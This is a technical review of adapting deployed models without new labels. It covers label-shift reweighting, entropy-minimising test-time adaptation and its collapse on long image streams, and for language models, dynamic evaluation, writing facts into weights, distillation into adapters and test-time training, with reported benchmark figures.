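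Every corrector in the audit left the forecaster's own parameters unchanged, and the audit did not test periodic retraining. It shows that a small module trained on late labels often fails to improve a frozen forecaster, but not whether refitting the whole forecaster would have done better. The delay was also constant within each run, whereas in a real service some labels arrive much later than others, and the late ones may differ systematically from the rest.

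## Updating without labels

Some services never receive the true outcomes of their predictions, so a deployed model can learn only from its inputs. If only the class frequencies have changed, a short calculation recovers the new frequencies from unlabelled data. If the inputs look different, most methods train the model on its own predictions, which can improve its accuracy for a while but later make it much worse.

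### When only the class frequencies change

Suppose a classifier flags 80% of positive cases and 10% of negative ones, according to labelled data from before its release. It now flags 24% of all cases. If s is the current share of positives, then

0.80s + 0.10(1 − s) = 0.24

and s = (0.24 − 0.10)/0.70 = 20%.

The operator can use this estimate to reweight the classifier's outputs. They multiply each class's predicted probability by the class's new share, divide it by the class's share in the training data, and rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose half of the training cases were positive and the classifier gives a new case a 60% probability of being positive. The weights are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for positive and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for negative. The products are 0.24 and 0.64, so the corrected probability is 0.24/0.88, or 27%. The correction changes the more likely class from positive to negative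 without changing the classifier's parameters.

Both steps assume pure label shift, with no change within each class. If that assumption fails, a change in the number of flags can have another cause. Suppose that last month 10% of cases were positive and the classifier flagged 17%. A rise to 24% this month could mean that the share of positives has doubled, or that a faulty instrument has raised the false-positive rate from 10% to about 18%.

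*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extended the calculation to many classes. It uses the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier predicts each class for each true class. Multiplying the frequencies of the predicted classes by the inverse of this matrix gives an estimate of the true frequencies. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate as long as the matrix has an inverse. Reweighting, however, works well only if the predicted probabilities are accurate.

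A weak classifier also gives noisy estimates. With 100 unlabelled cases, the standard error of the flagged share is 4.3 percentage points, and dividing by 0.70 raises it to 6.1. For a classifier that flags 50% of positives and 40% of negatives, the divisor would be 0.10 and the standard error about 49 points. More unlabelled cases reduce this noise, but not the error from a badly measured confusion matrix. If the developers had put the false-positive rate at 12% instead of 10%, the estimated share of positives would settle at 17.6% instead of 20%.

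### Tracking the class shares

*Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to class shares that keep changing. Even a single unlabelled case gives an estimate. In the example, a flagged case gives (1 − 0.10)/0.70 = 129% and an unflagged one gives −14%. Neither is a possible share, but because 24% of cases are flagged, the estimates average to the correct share of about 20% (0.24 × 129 − 0.76 × 14). Each case therefore works like a noisy label for the current share, and the operator faces the same choice between noise and lag as with real labels.

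In simulations with CIFAR-10 images, either dogs or cats made up 55% of the stream and each other class made up 5%. When the mix stayed constant, averaging all past estimates cut the error from 12.4% to 7.7%. When the mix switched every 10,000 images, the frozen model's error was 11.6%, and a window of 1,000 images reduced it to 7.8%. When the mix switched every 100 images, a window of 100 raised the error to 12.2%, because just after each switch the window contained mostly images from the previous mix.

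Wu and colleagues also tested a real stream of computer-science papers, sorting them into 23 categories by their abstracts. They trained the classifier on the older half of 233,748 papers and tested it on the newest quarter. The frozen model had an error of 27.2%. Gradient steps on the class weights reduced this to 25.5%, and averaging all past estimates reduced it to 25.6%, while using a window of 100 papers raised it to 30.1%. The best single set of weights, chosen with hindsight, also had an error of 25.6%, so nearly all of the benefit came from correcting the outdated category shares once rather than from following their later changes.

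Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, showed how to update the classifier itself under label shift. The current expected loss is the average of the losses on each class, weighted by the current class shares. The loss on each class can be measured on stored labelled data because the distribution of inputs within each class has not changed, so only the shares have to be estimated from the stream. Gradient steps on this weighted loss therefore need no new labels.

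Bai and colleagues proved that an ensemble of such learners has regret of order V_T^(1/3) T^(2/3) against the best moving sequence of parameters, where V_T is the total change in the class shares over T steps. Besbes and colleagues found the same order for noisy gradients from labelled data, so a learner can adapt to label shift at the same rate without labels.

*Online Label Shift* (Baby, Garg and colleagues, 2023) gets the same rate by reweighting a frozen classifier of any kind. Its method, FLH-FTL, combines averages over stretches of different lengths, so it needs no advance estimate of the drift. The regret grows as the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix shrinks, which happens when the classifier confuses classes. The proof treats this matrix as known exactly. To justify that, the paper limits the number of steps, T, to the order of √N, where N is the number of labelled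 examples from before release. A run of 1,000 steps would then need on the order of a million labels, far more than most of the paper's datasets contain.

The test of the method ran for 1,000 steps, with ten unlabelled examples at each step. The table gives the error rates when the class mix changed abruptly at random times.

| Dataset | Frozen model | Best single correction | FLH-FTL | Correction with the true shares |
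|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16% | 12% | 10% | 5.4% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 13% | 11% | 9.2% | 3.9% |
| Fashion (clothing images) | 15% | 7.9% | 7.7% | 3.7% |
| Paper categories | 23% | 20% | 19% | 7.7% |

FLH-FTL beat the frozen model on all four datasets but fell well short of the results with the true class shares, because ten examples per step give a poor estimate of a class mix that has just changed abruptly. Bai and colleagues' method, which updates the classifier's parameters, did worse than FLH-FTL on all four. These simulations satisfy the label-shift assumption exactly, so gains on real streams will usually be smaller, as they were for the real stream of papers.

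A later method also improves the features that the classifier computes. Wu, Datta and colleagues (2024), in *Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation*, trained the network to recognise how far an unlabelled image had been rotated, a task that needs no human labelling. After each update they refitted the last layer on stored training data. On CIFAR-10, FLH-FTL alone had an error of 12.0%. Adding feature updates after every 1,000 images reduced it to 7.5%, but updating after every ten images reduced it only to 11.2% and took about 70 times as long. The images within each class had not changed, so much of the gain probably came from the extra training data rather than from tracking a shift.

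### Entropy minimisation step by step

Reweighting cannot help when fog or a dirty lens changes the images themselves. The standard approach to this problem is *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), which updates a classifier after every batch of unlabelled images. Tent relies on batch normalization, a layer that puts each of the network's internal features on a common scale. The layer subtracts a mean μ from the feature, divides by a standard deviation σ, then multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β.

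For each batch, Tent takes four steps:

1. It replaces the values of μ and σ from training with the mean and standard deviation of the current batch.
2. It computes the predicted class probabilities for each image.
3. It computes the entropy of each prediction, −Σ p log p, and averages it over the batch.
4. It takes a gradient step on γ and β to lower this average. The other learned parameters stay fixed.

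Suppose a feature had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in training, and fog changes these to 6 and 2. A value one standard deviation above the mean drops from 14 to 8. The layer would normalize 8 to −0.5 using the training statistics, but to +1 using the batch's own statistics, the same as in clear weather.

The entropy measures how unsure a prediction is. For two classes, probabilities of 60% and 40% give an entropy of 0.67, 90% and 10% give 0.33, and complete certainty gives 0. Confident predictions are more often right, so Wang and colleagues use confidence in place of labels. But the loss does not depend on whether a prediction is correct. If z is the log-odds of the first class and p its probability, the gradient of the entropy with respect to z is −z·p(1 − p). A step against this gradient always moves z further from zero, which strengthens whichever class the model already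 favours.

Predicting the same class for every image, with complete certainty, also gives an entropy of zero. Wang and colleagues note that minimizing the entropy of a single prediction has this trivial solution. They try to prevent it by optimizing parameters that all images in a batch share, but it can still occur. Suppose four images have z = 1, 1, 1 and −1, and the only trainable parameter is a shift b added to all four. The three images assigned to the first class outweigh the fourth, so gradient steps increase b. At b = 1 the average entropy has fallen from 0.58 to 0.45 and the fourth image is on the boundary between the classes. Past that point the model assigns all four images to the first class, and the entropy keeps falling towards zero.

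### Batch statistics or gradient steps

Tent refreshes the batch statistics and takes gradient steps, and most of its gain on small images comes from the statistics. On CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with 15 artificial corruptions, Wang and colleagues measured an error of 40.8% for the frozen model at the highest severity. Refreshing the statistics alone reduced the error to 17.3%, and adding gradient steps reduced it to 14.3%, so the statistics accounted for 89% of the improvement. In this test the model adapted to the images before it was scored on them, rather than predicting first and updating afterward.

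Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, found a similar split when they scored the model as the images arrived. They tested all 15 corruptions at five severities, starting from the released model each time. Batch statistics alone raised average accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, and Tent raised it by 13.3. Each condition allowed only 50 gradient steps, so the steps had little chance to help or harm.

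Refreshing the statistics can make a model less accurate when there is little to correct. Each method did worse than the frozen model in six or seven of the 75 conditions. Nearly all of these were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus on which the frozen model was already at least 90% accurate. A likely reason is that 200 images give noisier estimates of μ and σ than the whole training set.

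Guha Majumdar and Saha also tested EATA, a successor to Tent that learns only from selected images. It skips images whose predictions have high entropy or resemble the average of earlier predictions, and it penalizes changes to parameters that mattered for the original data. On average, its accuracy was within 0.1 points of the accuracy with batch statistics alone. The similarity threshold they used probably explains this. With ten equally common classes, a confident prediction has a cosine similarity of 1/√10, or 0.32, to the average prediction. The threshold was 0.05, so the filter would have rejected almost every image. With 1,000 classes, the similarity is 0.03, which is below the threshold, so the filter accepts new images.

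The gradient steps contribute more on harder tasks. On ImageNet-C, which applies the same corruptions to photos of 1,000 classes, Tent's error was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for batch statistics alone. But gradient steps can make a poor model worse. A classifier trained on handwritten digits had a 71.3% error on photos of house numbers, and Tent raised it to 79.8%.

Normalizing with batch statistics can work poorly when most of a batch belongs to one class. *Generalized Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Continuous Dynamic Scenarios* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car, which sees mostly vehicles on a motorway and more pedestrians in a city. If most images in a batch show vehicles, the batch mean is close to the mean for vehicles, and subtracting it removes some of the information that identifies a vehicle. The paper's method instead uses statistics averaged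 over many batches and trains on a stored sample with balanced classes.

### Collapse on long streams

Early tests adapted a model to one corruption at a time, resetting it to the released parameters before the next. A deployed model would have to keep adapting as the corruptions changed. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark for this, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC). Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the previous standard test. Every image has two corruptions, and over successive images one gradually fades as the other grows, much as fog might turn to rain. The three difficulty levels are set so that a frozen ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, classifies about 34%, 17% or 2% of images correctly.

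Press and colleagues' own method, RDumb, uses EATA's filtered entropy loss without the penalty on parameter changes, and returns all parameters to their released values every 1,000 steps. They also tested CoTTA, in which a slowly changing copy of the model provides the training labels and each update resets a random 0.1% of the weights. The table gives accuracies for ResNet-50. The average also includes two older, shorter tests.

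| Method | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% | 20.5% |
| Batch statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% | 28.9% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 9.2% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% | 19.1% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% | 35.5% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% | 37.9% |

Tent's gradient steps more than cancelled the gain from its batch statistics. Errors can accumulate in γ and β because changes to them carry over to the next batch, whereas the statistics are recomputed for every batch. With regular resets, the gradient steps added 9.0 points to the average, slightly more than the 8.4 points from the statistics.

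The collapse had not shown up in short tests. EATA without its penalty seemed stable on a stream of 750,000 images, with 43.8% accuracy, but its accuracy on the medium version of CCC was 1.1%. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse in a stream of 256 batches, but a CCC run has about 117,000 batches.

Resets work because the model adapts quickly and deteriorates slowly. On corruptions set aside for tuning, the model updated with the filtered entropy loss reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and its accuracy then fell more slowly than it had risen. Accuracy varied little when the model was reset every 500, 1,000 or 2,000 steps (46.0%, 46.7% and 46.4%), but it fell to 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps.

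EATA's penalty did not always prevent collapse. On the medium version of CCC, a frozen ViT-B/16 vision transformer was right 42.0% of the time, compared with 38.5% when updated with EATA and 50.2% with RDumb. This network does not use batch normalization, so RDumb's gain of 8.2 points over the frozen model came entirely from gradient steps and resets.

### When to reset, and which layers

A full reset also discards useful adaptation. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reset the model only when it seems close to collapse, and often reset only some of its layers. They average the network's raw class scores over a batch, convert the average to probabilities and compute Σ p log p, which measures how concentrated the probabilities are. With 1,000 classes, this value is −6.9 if all classes are equally likely and 0 if one class has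 all the probability. They reset when the current value exceeds its running average.

The size of the excess determines the proportion of layers to reset, starting from the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin. If the proportion is 0.5 in a 15-layer network, the last eight layers return to their released values. A penalty then pulls parameters that were important for earlier data back towards their averages from before the reset.

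Lim and colleagues added this scheme to ROID, a method that continually blends the adapted weights with the released ones. The table gives their accuracies on CCC.

| Method | ResNet-50, easy | ResNet-50, medium | ResNet-50, hard | ViT-B/16, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% | 37.2% |
| ROID, no resets | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% | 42.5% |
| ROID, periodic full resets | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% | 46.0% |
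| ROID, adaptive partial resets | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% | 47.7% |

The paper's headline 44% improvement on the hard version is relative to periodic resets and amounts to 6.8 percentage points. On the other two versions, periodic resets slightly reduced ROID's accuracy, and adaptive resets raised it by about two points.

Partial resets helped most when old conditions came back. In one test, four severe corruptions repeated 20 times. With periodic full resets, accuracy was 35.6% on the first pass and 35.8% on the last. With adaptive partial resets, it rose from 35.7% to 43.0%. The adaptive scheme was also more accurate when each corruption lasted for a random time. On the hard version of CCC, it reached 21.6%, compared with 16.0% for periodic resets and 16.5% for no resets.

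The evidence for choosing when to reset is weaker than the evidence for partial resets. When Lim and colleagues removed one part of their method at a time, resetting all layers lowered average accuracy from 38.3% to 35.4%, and resetting at a fixed interval lowered it to 35.9%. But that interval was 20,000 steps, 20 times as long as RDumb's, so a better fixed interval might have recovered some of the lost accuracy. They also found that making resets easier to trigger improved accuracy even when the model was not collapsing.

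Concentrated predictions are ambiguous, because the classes in the stream may really have become less balanced. The running average helps because it rises when the imbalance persists. On a stream where images of the same class often arrived together, the adaptive scheme reached 49.1%, compared with 48.3% for ROID alone. A service without labels would still have trouble tuning such a method. Lim and colleagues chose their settings on a held-out part of the hard version of CCC, and Press and colleagues also needed labelled data to choose their interval.

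### Natural shifts and stronger models

Most of these results come from artificial corruptions, which leave the meaning of the labels unchanged. Turnbull, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts*, instead moved classifiers between datasets that differed in how people had collected and labelled the photos. Adaptation improved performance by up to 11.34%, but the best method depended on the shift. Entropy minimisation did best on clean photos. T3A, which leaves the network fixed and adjusts only a reference point for each class, did better when the datasets were further apart. No method that sees only the photos can learn that a new group of annotators uses the word "fear" differently.

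Lim and colleagues also ran their repeating test on four natural image domains with 109 classes. The frozen model's accuracy was 32.5%, and ROID's was 46.2%. Periodic resets gave 46.0% and adaptive resets 46.5%, so the choice of reset policy hardly mattered once the base method was stable.

Adaptation can still help better pretrained models, but the gains vary a lot. Of the nine networks that Press and colleagues tested on the medium version of CCC, RDumb raised the accuracy of the best frozen one from 47.8% to 58.4%. It raised the accuracy of Swin, another vision transformer, only from 33.2% to 36.5%, and on the hard version it lowered Swin's accuracy from 9.3% to 8.0%. Newer methods can still collapse. In the ViT-B/16 tests by Lim and colleagues, a 2025 method called REM beat adaptive resets by more than four percentage points on the easy and medium versions, but on the hard version its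 accuracy was 11.0%, below the frozen model's 14.8%.

Some recent methods for CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions, use no gradient steps. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026) estimates the changing class shares from the stream and reweights CLIP's outputs, as in the two-class example. *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment* (2025) describes ADAPT, which represents each class by a Gaussian distribution over image features. With a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, ADAPT averaged 50.8% accuracy on natural shifts, higher than any gradient-based method in the comparison.

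## Language models: changing weights or supplying context

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predicts every token from the ones before it. The text shows which token came next, so each prediction gets its label almost at once, without manual labeling. The loss on a token, measured in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and 25% gives 1.39.

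These automatic labels cover only the text. A model that answers customers' questions can learn from the wording of each question, but the wording doesn't show whether the model's answer was right. Training on the stream therefore reliably improves the prediction of similar text, but may not improve anything else.

### Dynamic evaluation

Updating a language model on the text it is reading is called dynamic evaluation. Mikolov and colleagues proposed it for neural networks in 2010, and Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, made the first detailed study of it. The method repeats four steps:

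1. The model predicts each token in a short segment of text.
2. The evaluator records the loss on the segment.
3. The parameters take one gradient step to lower that loss.
4. The model moves on to the next segment with the new parameters.

This is predict-then-update evaluation applied to text. Krause and colleagues used segments of five words or 20 characters and added a pull towards the released parameters θ_g:

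θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ − η∇L(sᵢ) + λ(θ_g − θᵢ₋₁)

Here L(sᵢ) is the loss on segment i. The last term shrinks the effect of all earlier updates by a fraction λ at every step, much like the return to the mean in the Kalman filter.

On Wikipedia articles, dynamic evaluation cut the perplexity (e raised to the average loss) of a strong recurrent network from 66.1 to 44.3. An earlier method, the neural cache, kept the weights frozen and cut perplexity from 65.8 to 52.0, a reduction nearly two thirds as large. The cache stores the network's past internal states along with the word that followed each one, and raises the probability of words that followed similar states.

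Krause and colleagues also took a model trained mostly on English Wikipedia and tested it on 500 passages of Spanish parliamentary debate, each 10,000 characters long. The updated model was clearly ahead of the frozen one after a few hundred characters, and its lead was still growing at the end. On familiar Wikipedia text, the lead was smaller and stopped growing after 2,000 to 3,000 characters. When both models continued a Spanish passage, the frozen one soon switched to English, while the updated one mixed Spanish words with invented ones that looked Spanish.

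### Context as the frozen model's rival

Most language models are now transformers, which can adapt to a text without changing their weights far better than those recurrent networks could. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately. The attention layer stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every token in the context window. It compares each new token with the stored keys and combines the values whose keys match best. A frozen transformer can therefore use a name or a fact after seeing it once.

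An operator can give a frozen model new information by searching a collection of documents and putting the relevant passages in the prompt, which is known as retrieval-augmented generation. But the context window is finite, and the computation per new token grows with the number of tokens in the window. Weight updates can store information that doesn't fit in the window, without increasing the computation per token.

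Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two approaches in *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation* (2024). They trained transformers with 150 million to 1 billion parameters on web text and tested them on 100 books from before 1919, joined into a sequence of 11.8 million tokens. In their main example, they first fine-tuned the model on other books from the same collection. The frozen model then had a loss of 2.26 nats per token, and continual updating reduced this to 2.23. The paper reports a loss of 2.20 for updating with a reset at the start of each book, but its total losses imply about 2.22.

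Resets helped because the updated model had adapted to the previous book. At the start of a new book, it often did worse than the frozen model, and it could take thousands of tokens to become clearly better.

They then compared context windows of 512 and 2,048 tokens using the same amount of computation. Without fine-tuning on old books, updating a model with the short window gave better results. Fine-tuning on 1,000 books reduced this advantage, and fine-tuning on 10,000 reversed it, making a longer window the better use of computation.

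Fine-tuning serves as the retraining step in this comparison. It adapts the model to the general difference between web text and old books, and this adaptation accounts for part of the benefit of updating. But updating still lowered the loss after fine-tuning, and beyond a certain point more fine-tuning did not reduce this benefit. The remaining benefit probably came from features of individual books, which a model can't learn from other books.

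### Current open models

The models in the 2024 study were small and built for research. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, October 2026) repeated the test on open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Each model read 32,000 tokens of a book through a window of 2,048 tokens. After every 128 tokens, Saka took one gradient step on the output matrices of the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks. Saka reset these matrices to their released values before the next book.

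| Model | Attention | Books | Reduction in loss (nats per token) | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Softmax | 98 | 0.216 | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Softmax | 20 | 0.227 | 8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Softmax | 20 | 0.145 | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Hybrid | 20 | 0.012 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Hybrid | 10 | 0.019 | 0.8% |

Softmax attention is the standard kind described above, named after the function that turns the matches into weights. With it, updating lowered the loss by 5 to 8%. A reduction of 0.216 nats raises the typical probability of the correct token by 24%, yet the updated matrices changed by only about 0.2% of their size. The loss fell on every book, and by a similar proportion on court opinions. These figures use the best step size for each model, but the loss for Qwen3-1.7B fell by at least 0.12 nats at every step size from 0.0003 to 0.03.

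On 20 of the books, Saka also gave the frozen Qwen3-1.7B the full 32,000 tokens of context. Its loss was 3.091 nats. With the short window, the loss was 3.093 for the frozen model and 2.922 for the updated model. Updating clearly beat the longer context, but this comparison covers only the smallest model. The extra 30,000 tokens lowered that model's loss by just 0.002 nats, so it apparently made almost no use of distant text. A frozen model that uses long contexts better would compare more favorably with updating.

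Updating increased the running time by 34 to 49%. An operator would also need a separate copy of the updated matrices for each document being read at the same time.

### Why hybrid models gain so little

In the hybrid models, three of every four blocks replace softmax attention with Gated DeltaNet, a kind of linear attention. Instead of storing every key and value, such a block keeps one matrix S of fixed size and changes it at each token. Leaving out the gate that lets old contents fade, the rule is

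S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

where k is the token's key, v its value and β a step size that the network sets for each token. The product Sk is the value that the matrix currently associates with the key, and the update moves it towards v. This is exactly a gradient step on ½‖Sk − v‖². With single numbers and k = 1, it becomes S + β(v − S), the same update as in the one-number model.

A hybrid model's trained weights therefore stay frozen, but its state changes in the same way as continually updated parameters. Saka's explanation is that this state already captures most of what a further gradient step would learn from the document. Results from two diffusion language models, which predict masked tokens within a block of text, fit this explanation. These models use softmax attention and have no such state, and updating them reduced loss by 8% in one and 17 to 20% in the other.

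The evidence does not isolate the cause, because Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B are similar in size but come from different releases, so they may differ in training as well as attention. A small gain from updating also does not show that a hybrid model predicts the text better than an updated softmax model.

### Better prediction without recall

Saka tested whether the updates had stored a document's content by asking questions about text that had dropped out of the window. The frozen model answered with either the full document or only its last 2,048 tokens in context. The updated model read the whole document, then answered with only the 2,048-token window.

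| Test | Model | Frozen, full document | Frozen, short window | Updated, short window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | Qwen3-4B | 84% | 32% | 31% |
| RULER, 16,000 tokens | Qwen3-4B | 81% | 18% | 18% |
| BABILong, 16,000 tokens | Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 23% | 23% |
| Topic of a court case | Qwen3.8-27B | 65% | 40% | 40% |

In the RULER and BABILong tests, models must find facts hidden in long texts. Updating recovered essentially none of the lost accuracy on these or the other long-document tests. The 27-billion-parameter model is a hybrid that hardly responds to updates, but the result was the same for Qwen3-4B, whose next-token loss had improved by 8%.

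Saka concludes that the gradient steps shift the model's output towards the document's vocabulary, names and style. This shift makes nearly every later token a little easier to predict, but it doesn't connect a particular question with its answer. Updating the last quarter of the blocks worked best, while updating the first quarter slightly raised the loss, which is consistent with this explanation.

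Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, found a similar gap with invented facts. In Qwen3 models of three sizes, a single gradient step on a fact lowered the loss on both the fact and the correct answer, but recall stayed at zero when the models had to produce the answer themselves. An update can make the right answer more probable without making it the most probable, so a lower loss is weak evidence that a model can recall a fact.

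### Writing facts into weights

More training on a fact does store it, but the model often can't use it when the wording or format of the question changes. Saka trained Qwen3-4B for 20 passes on one fact at a time. The model then answered the question correctly every time in its original wording, but only half the time when it was rephrased. In another test, Qwen3.8-27B correctly answered 78% of rephrased questions in the plain question-and-answer layout used for training. In the usual chat format it answered only 30%, compared with 80% when the fact was in the prompt.

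The same kind of training damaged other abilities. After Saka wrote 30 facts into Qwen3-4B one after another, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 86.5% to 48.5%. Answers that lacked the required marker accounted for 24 points of this 38-point drop, and under more lenient grading the score fell by 14 points. With training steps a fifth as large, the score still fell by 36 points under strict grading and 11 under lenient grading, and the model answered only 10% of rephrased questions about the facts, instead of 23%.

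Better training examples avoid part of the problem. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 invented facts into Qwen3-4B in sequence, including one about a metal that melts when cooled. When they trained on the same statement of each fact in two formats, the final model answered only 1% of questions about the first 19 facts correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, including paraphrases, questions and consequences, it answered 46% correctly. Three forms of distillation gave 13 to 31%. With the fact in its prompt, the original model scored 91%, although under more lenient grading.

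O'Neill and colleagues found that a model's memory of a fact depended on how they trained it on later facts. They trained the model on one fact, then on ten more, and varied the training method for each stage separately. When the later facts used repeated statements, accuracy on the first fact was 8 to 9%, regardless of how they had trained the first fact, compared with 44 to 48% when the later facts used varied examples.

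A model can fail to answer questions about a fact that is still stored in its weights. In 54 cases where the model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, a typical 69% of the original increase in the statement's log-probability remained. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) gives more direct evidence that access is the problem. The researchers taught Pythia-410M, a small language model, the capitals of places from ordinary sentences. When they later asked for the capitals in a different form, recall was 2.4%. Using the same training sentences, but shifting the model's internal state during training towards the state that another form of request produces, raised recall to 94.3%, compared with 10.0% for a random shift.

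Updated weights can even beat retrieval when the search works badly. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports that models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters correctly answered 82% and 90% of questions about 2,000 obscure Wikidata facts from their updated weights alone. Retrieval did better with a clean index of single sentences, but worse with an index of longer chunks of text, as in many production systems. Updated weights and retrieval together reached 98 to 99%. But with the chunked index, adding retrieval made the smaller model worse, because a wrong passage could override a correct answer from its weights.

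### Distilling a conclusion into an adapter

Distillation trains a model to imitate another model's outputs, or its own outputs under different conditions. Saka used distillation to write conclusions into a model's weights as behaviour. Each conclusion was a simple rule for classifying sets of three integers. The model first judged new cases with the rule in its prompt, and Saka then trained it to give the same judgements without the rule. The training changed only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to each frozen weight matrix.

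The score was the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Over 100 trials, Qwen3-8B scored 0.83 without the rule in its prompt and 0.84 with it. The hybrid Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.88 either way. After ordinary next-token training on the text of the rule, the model scored 0.50, even though it could recite the rule perfectly.

Distillation also did less damage. The adapters reduced the models' ability to follow a different rule in the prompt by one or two points. In a related test, Saka distilled a rule into the MLP output matrices of Qwen3-8B, and the model's GSM8K score changed by 1 to 1.5 points. Comparing this with the 36 to 38 points lost after fact writing exaggerates the difference between the methods, because the fact-writing test wrote 30 facts into a smaller model, while the distillation test wrote a single rule. The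 adapter also needs a small step size. At four times the step size, with correct labels instead of the model's own, it learned the rule almost perfectly but lost 18 points on following other rules.

Distilling a model's own judgements mainly makes permanent what the model can already do with the right prompt. Qwen3-8B matched court cases to the correct legal holdings 69.0% of the time. Training it on its own judgements lowered this to 65.5%, while training an adapter on 1,024 correct labels raised it to 77.5%.

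### Models trained to use their own updates

Dynamic evaluation starts from weights whose training took no account of later updates. Ordinary training minimises the average of ℓₜ(W₀), the loss at each token with fixed weights W₀. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, instead minimise

(1/T) Σ ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

where Wₜ₋₁ are the weights after the updates on all earlier tokens. During training, their method, TTT-E2E, runs these updates on each sequence, then adjusts the starting weights W₀ to lower the total loss. This requires differentiating through the updates themselves. In practice the model takes one step per 1,000 tokens, changes only the MLPs in the last quarter of its blocks, and has a second, fixed MLP in each of those blocks to protect earlier knowledge.

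In a simplified transformer without attention, ordinary dynamic evaluation hardly improved predictions, while TTT-E2E came close to the results of full attention. In models with 3 billion parameters, TTT-E2E with an attention window of 8,000 tokens had a lower loss than full attention at every context length up to 128,000 tokens, and it processed a 128,000-token text 2.7 times as fast. The full-attention models benefited from distant text, unlike the frozen model in Saka's comparison, so this comparison is better evidence that updates can replace a long context for predicting text.

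The updates explain only part of TTT-E2E's advantage, since it was already ahead in the first 1,000 tokens, before its first update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that its starting weights can specialise in the tokens that come next because later updates will prepare the model for the rest. Training took 3.4 times as long as with full attention at a context of 8,000 tokens, where most training usually takes place.

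TTT-E2E still lost exact details. In a test that hides a passkey in 128,000 tokens, full attention found the passkey 99% of the time and TTT-E2E found it 6% of the time. A model with the same short attention window as TTT-E2E but no updates found it 7% of the time. This result doesn't support Saka's expectation that training a model to use its updates will let it retrieve details.

*In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) got better results on recall with a different update. For each token, the method adds a product of two vectors to an MLP's output matrix. One vector is the MLP's internal activation at that token, and the other represents the tokens that follow. If a similar activation occurs again, the matrix pushes the output towards what followed the first time. The model applies these updates after each chunk of text and discards them at the end of the document.

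Feng and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B about 35 billion tokens of further training, with and without this mechanism. On RULER, updates raised accuracy from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000. In models trained from scratch with a short attention window, updates raised accuracy at 8,000 tokens from 9.9% to 26.8%. Full attention without updates reached 38.1%, so the updates recovered only some of the missing details.

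### Which changes favour weights, and which favour context

Weight updates work best when a change affects many tokens and rough statistics are enough, as with a new language, an unfamiliar style or a specialised vocabulary. Context works best for information that may appear only once and whose exact wording or value matters, such as recent facts, corrections and a user's instructions. An operator can replace this information in the prompt when it changes again.

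*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods of adaptation, mostly on Qwen3-8B. It tests changed facts using edits made to Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. Most methods learned almost nothing from these edits. The best two scored about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the original model. These results exclude the many edits that only changed formatting, and they give credit for partly correct answers. Before the researchers made these two corrections, learning new facts seemed to damage old ones. Under self-distillation, for example, the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. The damage largely disappeared after the corrections. None of the eight methods looked up the relevant article for each question, which would have been the natural way to use a frozen model.

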